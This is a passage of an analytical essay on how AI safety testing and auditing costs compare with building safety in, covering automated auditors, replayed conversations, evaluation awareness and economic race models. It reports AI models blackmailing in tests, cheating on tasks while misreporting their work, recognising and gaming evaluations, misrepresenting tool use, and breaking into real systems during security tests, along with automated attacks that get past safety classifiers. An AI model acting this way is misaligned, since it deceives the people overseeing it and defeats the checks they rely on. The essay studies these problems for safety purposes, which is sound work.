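The researchers had more success training the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. In the tests, by contrast, the AI itself faces the dilemma and has to act. Yet 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice matched the result that had taken about 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and this model also did better on an older version of the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time when the researchers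 left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

They also tried training on documents about the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 per cent to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate experiments, the benefits of training on such documents persisted after later reinforcement learning.

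The difference between the two approaches also appeared in released models. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases similar to the test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from those cases, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

Both fixes were cheap by the standards of a large AI company, and the better one used less data. Without the audit, Anthropic would have had two fixes with similar scores and no good way to choose between them. The case therefore supports the view that checking safety is harder than building it in. The audit was automated, and Kutasov and colleagues do not give its price, so the case does not show that checking cost more money.

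It also shows that the choice of training method affects how much checking a developer needs to do afterwards. The training has to avoid cases like those in the test, or else the test stops being informative and the developer has to find another one. However, Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

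### When doing gets cheaper faster than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the whole economy around a similar imbalance. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power grows and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience, and on how long people have to wait to see whether a decision was good. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

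Comparing the two costs gives four kinds of work:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

In this account, chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code caught on early because users can judge the output in seconds. Longer and more important tasks tend to fall into the Runaway Risk Zone, where a firm can profit from using unchecked work because it keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk.

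Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of qualified checkers to shrink, because firms automate the junior jobs in which people used to gain expertise. Meanwhile, senior experts turn what they know into training data for the AI systems that replace them. In this model, alignment decays unless people increase their oversight as AI becomes more capable.

The model is a theory about people checking AI's work, and it doesn't measure what safety testing costs an AI developer. A firm that relies on human checkers has to keep paying them for as long as it uses the AI. A developer that tests an AI system before release can spread the expense over billions of uses, so even a very large bill may come to almost nothing per use. This makes safety testing look more affordable than the model suggests, although it doesn't shorten the wait for the tests.

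The argument also assumes that the cost of verification will fall slowly, which depends on people doing the checking. Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI can take over, because an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks and so create false confidence. They do think better tools for observing AI systems could make human checkers more productive. If AI checkers proved reliable, the gap might not widen.

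The point about incentives still applies to AI developers. A developer gains from releasing a model early, while much of the harm from an undetected fault may fall on others. It will therefore tend to buy less verification than the public would want, even when it can easily afford more.

### Products that ship without proof

The main objection to this view is that hardly any product meets the standard of proof the view seems to require, and even aircraft software does not. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the certification rules for aircraft software required a very low failure rate, stated that nobody could prove it, and allowed some weaker kind of evidence instead. Some people called this account a caricature.

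Self-driving cars also went into public use before they had driven 275 million miles. Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, when its cars drove about 74,000 miles there without a human driver. By 2024 the figure was 20.9 million miles, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Most of the safety evidence came after release and was favourable, as the title of IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* indicates. Comparing the cars with human drivers still took a lot of work, because companies and human drivers report crashes differently. Researchers could not make the comparison for companies that did not disclose their mileage.

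An AI developer could also find and fix faults after release, which would be sensible for most faults. This works for cars because each failure does limited damage and people notice it. As Karnofsky put it, the worst case tends to be "a handful of accidents", after which the manufacturer recalls the cars and changes the design. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and gained enough power to resist correction, the developer could not recall it. Such a system would be more like Yudkowsky's space probe, which has to work the first time.

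This reply applies only to systems that could do irreversible harm. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues judged that a failure such as a tendency to blackmail would not yet be catastrophic, because models were not capable enough. If they were right, developers could reasonably have treated those models more like cars than space probes. But that judgement goes out of date as models become more capable, and developers need to notice when it does.

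How much testing verification takes also depends on how much risk people will accept. When nobody can prove that a system meets a strict standard, Littlewood and Strigini thought people could use it with limited confidence, not use it, or set a looser standard, at least at first. They thought that a looser standard should be an open social and political decision about acceptable risk, and that engineers should not stretch the evidence to avoid that decision. By the rule of three, accepting a 1 in 100 chance of failure per task means running 300 trials without a failure, while a limit of 1 in a million requires 3 million, so each developer in a race has a reason to prefer the looser standard.

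## The view that checking is becoming cheap too

Large tests are expensive partly because people read transcripts slowly, and AI models now do much of the reading. After discovering in 2026 that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). At ten minutes a transcript, that review would have taken about 900 people a year.

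If AI models do such work well, verification may soon take as few resources as implementation. The race-defusal argument would then have the premise it lacks, because developers could quickly find out whether a method they had applied worked. Some people add that developers will gladly pay for verification, since evidence of safety helps them sell and deploy their systems.

### Why developers might pay for checking

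Rinehart credits competition with producing better alignment tools, in response to someone who worried that it would lead AI companies to skimp on testing. Rinehart's main example is Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor. Misalignment scores on Petri's tests fell sharply during 2025, even as models became more capable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made progress, but xAI did not. Leike, who now leads alignment work at Anthropic, said that auditors like this give researchers "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score they can improve step by step.

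This optimism draws on an idea from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that societies mostly learn what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. Each correction adds to what people know and makes the next one easier. Rinehart does not promise that corrections will keep pace with AI, and grants that the 2025 trend may not hold for much more capable models.

A bolder commercial argument is that whoever can show that their system is aligned will be able to deploy it first. Nobody would knowingly allow the release of an AI system with a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, just as no drug regulator would approve a medicine with that risk. The public response to advanced AI may be as clumsy as the response to covid, but it could still be strong enough to stop a system whose safety is in doubt. How soon a developer could deploy would then depend on alignment,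 so even one who cared only about winning would invest heavily in it. The developer would also need evidence clear enough to convince everyone else.

On this argument, developers would compete on verification as they do on speed or price. But that works only if someone outside the company can block a doubtful system and can tell good evidence from bad. Regulators and journalists who follow public releases may not know what a company is running internally. Developers would also have a reason to produce evidence that persuades people, which is not always the evidence that would reveal a fault. Nor does the argument imply that good evidence will be easy to get. People may be unable to supervise systems much more capable than themselves, so the safety of those systems could remain unclear until very late.

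### An AI that audits another AI

To test by hand whether a model will blackmail someone, researchers have to invent a company, write its emails, build the tools the model will use, run the model and read what it did. Petri does most of this automatically.

A researcher starts by writing a *seed instruction*, a plain-language description of a situation or behaviour to investigate. An AI model called the *auditor* makes a plan and starts a conversation with the *target*, the model under test. The auditor plays the user and invents tools for the target, making up the results when the target uses them. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. Afterwards, another AI model, the *judge*, scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other faults, and the researcher reads the transcripts with the worst scores. Many of these conversations can run at once, and Anthropic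 says that testing an idea takes only minutes of hands-on work.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. In some scenarios, a model working for a fictional company found evidence of wrongdoing, and models sometimes tried to report the company even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. The researchers then changed one feature at a time and found that the models' behaviour depended heavily on how much independence their instructions gave them and on whether the company's leaders were involved. Experiments like these would be tedious to set up by hand.

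Anthropic said when it gave Petri away that it had used the tool in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. By January 2026, Petri had 181 seed instructions. Two auditors each ran every instruction once, producing 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored every transcript.

That is enough to compare models, but a developer cannot tell from the scores how often a model will misbehave in use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that a model's absolute score depends on how many of the seed instructions give it an opportunity to misbehave, and that this number is largely arbitrary. A developer can choose between two training methods without knowing the absolute rate, but needs at least a rough idea of it to decide whether to release a model.

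Automated tests also make it faster to find fixes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train ten faults out of a model, including deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and tried to improve its scores on public tests. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to devise them. The improvements carried over to a test on which the agents had not tried to improve scores, to audits with Petri, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

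Chen and colleagues chose these faults because tests for them already existed. They contrast these faults with problems where people cannot reliably judge whether a solution works, and where an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed. When Anthropic announced the work, it still called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". The experiment is therefore good evidence that implementation is taking fewer resources wherever a trustworthy test exists, but much weaker evidence that the same is true of trustworthy tests themselves.

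Leike's idea of hill-climbing also has a problem. The more researchers train a model to do well on an audit, the less they can learn from a good result on it, as Anthropic found with its blackmail tests. Researchers usually guard against this by holding some tests back. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, gave an AI agent 12 hours to restore a model's safety training after it had been removed. The agent could check its progress on 338 questions as often as it liked, but the experimenters kept another 337 to test the version it finally chose. A company that releases a new model every few months would have to keep writing new tests to do this properly.

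### Replaying real conversations

An invented test can miss problems nobody thought of, and it is often recognizable as a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to reduce both weaknesses by using conversations people have already had.

OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with its current model and removes identifying details. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and an unreleased model writes the next reply. Automated auditors search these replies for new kinds of misconduct, while AI graders count the known kinds. If 12 in 100,000 replies contain a certain kind of lie, OpenAI forecasts the same rate after release. Once the model is public, the company repeats the count on real conversations to check the forecast.

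OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misconduct. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, focused on faults that became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the fault would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases, or 92 per cent. OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, was right in 7 of the 13, about what chance would give. All 13 cases concerned forbidden content, the only kind of fault the older method covers. Across all the tracked faults, including deception about tools, the simulation was right 84 per cent of the time.

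The forecasts of how often each fault would occur were usually close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. But the frequency of most faults does not change much between models, so close forecasts are easy to make. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that every fault would be as common as it had been in the previous model. When a fault's frequency did change substantially, the simulation made the better forecast in 8 of 11 cases.

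The simulation badly underestimated *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software, and engineers may be able to remove those differences. They also found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. That is encouraging, but it is only one discovery, and the fault was fairly common.

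The best result concerns whether the model could tell it was being tested. OpenAI showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations as tests. It also classified 5.4 per cent of the real ones as tests, largely because some users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. For conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9 and 100 per cent.

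OpenAI has adapted the method for models that it has not yet started using internally. It replayed about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used a coding agent, with GPT-5.5 in the agent's place. An agent can issue hundreds of commands in a session, and letting an untested model run them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to detect, so another AI model simulated the results of the commands. When the simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code and other records, a judge trying to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

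Most of the effort goes into building the system once. After that, OpenAI can cover more situations by using more computing, without having staff write new tests. But the method needs old conversations to replay, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see private ones. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outsider could use this for rough comparisons, but the company that wants to release a model has the best cheap evidence about it.

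Replaying conversations is also a poor way to find rare disasters. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10 per cent chance of including an example. Ruling out such a rate would take about 30 million simulated conversations, by the rule of three.

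### Automated attacks on safeguards

Anthropic runs a *bug bounty*, which rewards outsiders who find ways past its safeguards. In February 2026 it set out to build an automated attacker at least as good as the hundreds of participants. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of its safety targets, gives a deadline of January 2027 and includes a warning that progress might be hard to predict. The company met the target in October, almost three months early.

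Anthropic tested the automated attacker against *classifiers*, programs that monitor conversations and block help with biological weapons. It used eight questions from the bounty and three generations of classifiers, which made 24 contests. Anthropic reports that the attacker beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. The attacker took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounty had taken weeks to months.

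This is the strongest evidence that verification is becoming easier, because it shows a saving in calendar time, which matters most in a race. It also shows that some of the work people thought had to happen in sequence did not. The bounty took months because people needed that long to think of attacks, and a machine can try many more in a day.

The task suits automation unusually well, though, because an attacker soon learns whether an attempt got past the classifier and can keep adjusting the attack until it works. A researcher looking for a hidden motive gets no such signal. Beating every human entrant also doesn't reveal how many weaknesses both the people and the machine missed. A developer can be confident about the weaknesses it has found and fixed, but it still has to estimate how many remain.

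### When a model recognises the test

The companies that built these tools do not think they have solved the problem. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, reported OpenAI's view that the industry had not made enough progress to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that methods for monitoring models are advancing too slowly compared with the models. Part of the difficulty is evaluation awareness. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

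Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable real work, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognised a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose improved its score substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered the score.

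*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment on Anthropic's models that seems to be evidence against this view. peralice gave models a task they could complete by cheating, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice began the prompt with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate dropped to 7 per cent. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days, tried the comparison on one task, and calls the findings very tentative.

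The two results may be compatible. The added line told Fable 5.2 that it was in a test, but it also hinted that the test was about its behaviour rather than its skill. By Hsu and Arnesen's account, that hint is what should change the score. If so, a developer needs to know what a model thinks each test is for, and can't learn this by counting how often the model mentions being tested.

peralice also came across a problem with reading results quickly. Fable 5.2 had cheated so rarely on a wider set of tasks that the few cases marked as cheating looked like errors by the automated grader. On closer inspection, the grader was right. The model had said that its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered. A person skimming the transcripts had believed the model.

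A model's recognition that it is being tested can spoil tests of ability too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model worked out which test of online research it was taking and obtained the answers, so its score overstated its research ability. A developer that relied on such a score might waste time preparing for dangers that the model did not yet pose, though this is a less serious mistake than overlooking a danger.

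Developers can make tests harder to recognise. For the second version of Petri, Anthropic added a program that checks each of the auditor's messages and has the auditor rewrite any that seem unrealistic. Staff also revised the seed instructions, for example by adding specific names and places. These changes reduced the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47 per cent. Anthropic has no firm evidence about how much the changes reduced recognition that the models did not state.

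Making the tests more realistic meant that the opportunities for misconduct came later in the conversation, surrounded by ordinary material, and some models missed them. A model that misses these opportunities will get a good score without having resisted them.

Some clues that a model is being tested cannot be removed. If researchers want to know what a model does with unusual authority or secret information, they have to offer it those things, and the offer may reveal that it is being tested. OpenAI's replayed conversations avoid this problem by staying close to everyday use, but everyday conversations rarely give a model the chance to do anything catastrophic. Tests are therefore least realistic in the situations that matter most. Karnofsky's King Lear problem is the extreme case, since no past conversation resembles a situation in which a model has a real chance to seize power.

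### What more testing time would buy

Extra testing is very good at finding some faults and useless for finding others. Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 10 per cent chance of a fault that shows up in one test in 1,000, a 10 per cent chance of a fault that appears only in real use because the model recognises every test, and an 80 per cent chance of neither. If the developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures, the chance of the visible fault falls to about 0.5 per cent. The chance of the hidden fault rises slightly, to 11 per cent, because the tests have nearly ruled out the visible one. The total risk falls from 20 per cent to just under 12 per cent.

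If the developer continues to 30,000 tests and still sees no failures, the total risk falls only to about 11 per cent. The first 3,000 tests are well worth running, but the next 27,000 take nine times as long and barely reduce the risk.

In practice, a model may recognise most tests but not all. If it recognises 95 per cent and behaves perfectly in those, only 150 of the 3,000 tests can reveal the fault. The developer would need 60,000 tests to learn as much as from 3,000 unrecognised ones. A reduction as large as the one Anthropic achieved with Petri would lower the recognised share from 95 per cent to about 50 per cent, and the number of tests needed to 6,000. Making the tests more realistic could therefore save as much time as buying ten times as many computers. These numbers are invented, and the calculation depends on the model showing the fault in every test it does not recognise, but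 they help explain why a few realistic tests can reveal more than many obvious ones.

Besides running more tests, a developer can use extra time to apply methods that read a model's internal states, which may expose a model that behaves well only for show. In its goals for 2026, Anthropic warned that applying these methods to new frontier models might take longer than the time available before release. It also said that it would usually allow temporary internal use of a model before its alignment audit was complete. Time is the constraint on this kind of checking, and a few more weeks could teach a developer something that no number of test conversations would.

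More time also gives people a chance to notice what an automated search missed. When Anthropic first looked for break-ins during cybersecurity tests, it wanted to disclose them quickly, so it had AI agents find the relevant transcripts. The agents found about 141,000, which contained three incidents, but they missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the missing set weeks later, while gathering material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, which a more thorough search of the original 141,000 could not have found. The later search of 481 million transcripts found no other incident as serious.

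The instructions in those cybersecurity tests said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that believes it is in a test can therefore still cause real harm, and a developer cannot assume that this belief always makes a model more careful.

Anthropic would also have learned little from more testing about why the models did it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames lax security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, so it had the knowledge that testing is meant to provide but lacked a fix for them or a secure enough place to run the models.

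A check that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Anthropic used to review a sample of its training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution. The review found no problems that other checks had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later repeat also found nothing. Dropping a redundant check is sensible, but the review would also have found nothing if the data had faults it could not detect. One way to test the review is to plant faults deliberately and see whether it catches them. Anthropic has tested its broader case for alignment on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended.

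Nobody knows how many of the remaining dangerous faults are ones that a model hides during tests. If many are, a compulsory waiting period or any other protection for testing time will achieve less than people who worry about rushed testing hope. A developer could spend an extra month repeating tests that its model recognises, lose a month of its lead and learn almost nothing. That month would be much better spent studying the model's internal workings, building tests from real use, or letting outsiders look for faults the company had missed.

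## What race models predict when the cost of safety is testing time

A month of testing can use up a month of a developer's lead. Whether the developer will accept that depends on how close its rivals are, how bad a failure would be and how much the test is likely to reveal. Mathematical models of AI races include some of these factors, but most treat the burden of implementing and verifying safety as a single quantity, which makes it hard to see what happens when implementation becomes easy and verification doesn't.

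### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, teams differ so much in capability that cutting safety rarely changes who wins. The model also has a measure of *enmity*, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

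Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ on average. But its own AI also becomes more dangerous, which costs it ε/n on average, because it would have won anyway with probability 1/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

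se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With five teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the risk is 80 per cent. Having only two teams would reduce it to 50 per cent, and halving the enmity between five teams would reduce it to 60 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If the five teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the risk rises from 80 to 83 per cent. When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which uses up its entire lead.

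### Putting a price on safety

In this model, a unit of safety always costs a unit of score. To represent cheaper alignment, one can multiply safety by a price k, so that a team's score becomes c − ks. Dividing every score by k doesn't change which is highest, and it gives c/k − s. This is the original model with μ/k in place of μ, so the risk of disaster becomes

1 − μ/(ken)

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) similarly interprets μ as the difficulty of developing the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

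For five teams with full enmity and μ = 1, halving the price of safety from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 80 to 60 per cent. At a price of 0.25 the risk is 20 per cent, and at 0.2 it disappears. This is the race-defusal argument in mathematical form. If the price is low enough, even if it isn't zero, every team chooses complete safety at any level of enmity.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Developers who give up little performance for safety stay safe even when their rivals are close behind. If they must give up a lot of performance, subsidies that bring rivals closer together encourage every developer to cut back on safety.

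If the original price of 1 consists of 0.4 for implementation and 0.6 for verification, research that eliminates the implementation part lowers the price to 0.6 and the risk from 80 to 67 per cent. If verification had accounted for only 0.2, eliminating the implementation part would have removed the risk entirely. The race-defusal argument can therefore still hold, but only if the verification part is small enough.

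Even this version of the model is too favorable to the argument, because it assumes that teams do implementation and verification in fixed proportions. A real developer can apply a safety method that doesn't slow it down and skip the test. The model also leaves out the main reason to test, which is that a team could learn its AI is unsafe and decide not to use it.

### A race with a separate test

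A small example with invented numbers can include that stage. Suppose a developer has a free method that makes its system safe with probability 0.9. Using a safe system is worth 100 to the developer, and using an unsafe one costs it 200. If it uses the system without testing, the expected value is

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70

A test would catch half of all unsafe systems and never raise a false alarm. If the system fails the test, the developer shelves it and gets nothing. Testing halves the chance of using an unsafe system, so the expected value becomes

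0.9 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 80

A developer without rivals would always run this test. But if a rival has probability r of arriving first during the delay, leaving the developer with nothing, testing is worth only 80 × (1 − r). That is more than 70 only if r is below 12.5 per cent.

Suppose research then produces a method that works with probability 0.99. Using the system untested is now worth 97 and using it after a test is worth 98, so testing is worthwhile only if r is below about 1 per cent. If a rival is equally likely to arrive on any day and takes six months on average, the developer would accept about 24 days of testing with the first method and less than two days with the second.

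A more trusted method therefore makes skipping the test more tempting but less harmful. An untested system built with the new method is unsafe only 1 per cent of the time, while the old method with a test leaves a 5 per cent chance of using an unsafe system.

A smaller improvement could increase the risk, however. Suppose r is 10 per cent. With the original method, the developer runs the test and has a 5 per cent chance of using an unsafe system. If the method improves from 90 to 93 per cent, the highest acceptable r falls to about 8 per cent. The developer stops testing, and its chance of using an unsafe system rises to 7 per cent. When a test catches half of all failures, an improved method that leads developers to skip the test must at least halve the failure rate to avoid increasing the risk.

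In 2022, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asked in its *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* whether AI would become safer if a breakthrough, known to every company and government, made many AI systems safe with little loss of performance. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research "alone may not be enough".

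The developer's choice also depends on how good the test is. This table gives the highest chance of being overtaken at which testing still pays:

| Share of failures the test catches | Method works 90% of the time | Method works 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 20.5% | 1.8% |

A test that the model usually recognises might belong in the top row, where tests are hardly worth waiting for. Research that improves tests therefore helps catch more failures and makes developers more willing to run the tests. Research that makes tests faster also helps, by reducing r.

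This assumes that the developer bears the full cost of a failure. If other people bear nine-tenths of it, a failure costs the developer 20 instead of 200, and the threshold for the original method falls from 12.5 per cent to about 1 per cent. Higher stakes raise the threshold. If a failure costs the developer 2,000, even the method that works 99 per cent of the time is worth testing when r is as high as 11 per cent.

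The developer also has to act on its estimate of the method's reliability, which may be wrong. Suppose it believes that a method works 99 per cent of the time when the true figure is 90, and r is 5 per cent. It will skip the test and get an expected value of 70, although testing would have given it 76. A developer in this position needs testing partly to learn how reliable the method is, and therefore how much testing it needs.

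So far the rival has been a fixed probability, but it also has to decide whether to test. Suppose two developers finish building at the same moment, and only the first to use its system gets anything. If both test, each has an even chance of being first and an expected payoff of 40. (This ignores the possibility that one fails the test and the other goes ahead.) If only one skips the test, it is certain to be first and gets 70, while the other gets nothing. If both skip, each has an expected payoff of 35. Each developer does better by skipping the test whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both tested. Making safety cheaper to implement can't help, because the example already assumes that implementation is free.

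### Separating money from time

The main later models don't let a developer choose separately how much safety to build in and how long to test. A few distinguish the money that safety costs from the time it takes. That distinction is a useful substitute because extra money can speed up building safety in more easily than it can speed up testing.

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race between AI developers over many rounds. In each round, a team that takes safety precautions pays a cost c, and a team that skips them avoids this cost and moves s times as fast. The teams share a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. If alignment added no cost, c would fall to zero, but teams that take precautions would still be slower.

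That difference can be enough to keep the race going. Suppose the market is worth 100 a round and an unsafe team moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, the figure in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses a similar game as an experiment. Two safe teams get 50 each, but if one abandons its precautions, it gets 60 and its rival gets 40. These payoffs leave out the prize for winning the race, which makes speed more attractive, and the risk of disaster, which makes it less so.

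The 2019 model also includes a chance that someone discovers a team's unsafe work, in which case nobody uses its product that round. In the same example, the unsafe team loses its advantage if that chance is above one in six. Inspection can therefore remove the advantage, which free precautions cannot do, provided that inspectors can tell who has skipped the safety work.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates time from money in more detail. In the model, each AI lab divides its computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. The period modelled starts when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the best pace for the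 labs as a group, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1 per cent.

Devoting more computing to safety helps much less than slowing down. If every lab has to devote 25 per cent of its computing to safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. This is partly because Gan assumes that half of safety learning depends on time alone, while the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing devoted to safety. Raising that share fivefold therefore speeds up learning by only 62 per cent, whereas the slower pace gives labs almost four times as long to learn.

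The percentages are illustrations, because nobody has measured how safety knowledge grows with time and computing, and Gan takes several of the other figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan models safety research, which improves later systems, and doesn't include a test that could stop a lab from using a finished one. The model does show that a large safety budget is a poor substitute for time if learning is slow. Gan applies this to an accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. The audits may reduce risk by encouraging more work on safety, but in the model each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

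### Waiting when everyone shares the disaster

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a catastrophe may not make AI developers test for longer, because a catastrophe would also hit a developer who waited. Economists often value the option to delay an irreversible investment because a company can learn more before committing. In their reasoning, waiting is worth more when the possible loss is greater, so the risk of a catastrophe should lead to longer testing.

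Two sides compete to deploy the first AGI, at a cost of I. With probability π it is aligned, and the side that deployed it wins a prize V. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each side D. In the version where the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

A disaster does the same harm, D, to the leader and the follower, so D cancels out when a side decides whether to lead or follow. Each side prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than I.

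Suppose AGI has a 0.9 probability of being aligned, deploying it costs 10, and a disaster would cost each side 1,000. Each side would rather lead than follow for any prize above about 11, but the leader expects to gain from deploying AGI only if the prize is above about 122. Tan calls the range between these prizes the "suicide region", because both sides race there even though they expect to lose by it. Doubling the cost of the disaster raises the region's upper limit to about 233.

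This result depends heavily on what happens when one side waits. In Tan's formula for alignment, π = 1 − e^(−λτ), success becomes more likely as the time spent on safety, τ, increases. But the harm from a disaster, D, cancels out only because Tan compares deploying now with letting a rival deploy now, when the rival is certain to do so and the risk is the same. If waiting gave both sides another month of testing, the later deployment would be safer, and a larger D would be a stronger reason to wait. Tan leaves the value of waiting to future research. He also points out that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, using a model where the players choose before the race begins, found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first.

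A side that trusts its own method more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it believes its own AGI would be aligned with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.8, it expects going first to save it a tenth of the cost of a disaster, or 100. That is more than the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Both sides can believe their own method is more reliable if neither can verify its method to the other's satisfaction.

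Time in this model covers both safety research and testing, so Tan doesn't separate implementation from verification. One proposed remedy does give certification its own role. A developer would hand over a deposit before deploying AGI, and would lose it by deploying without independent safety certification, whether or not anything went wrong. A deposit of 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, would remove the suicide region. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post that much, but a smaller deposit would still shrink the region.

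### Tests that fall behind

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models testing alone, with no cost of building safety in. It places all dangerous abilities on a single scale and gives the tests at each level a certain sensitivity. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level of danger any test has detected. Tests can miss dangers but never raise false alarms, so the estimate never exceeds the true level.

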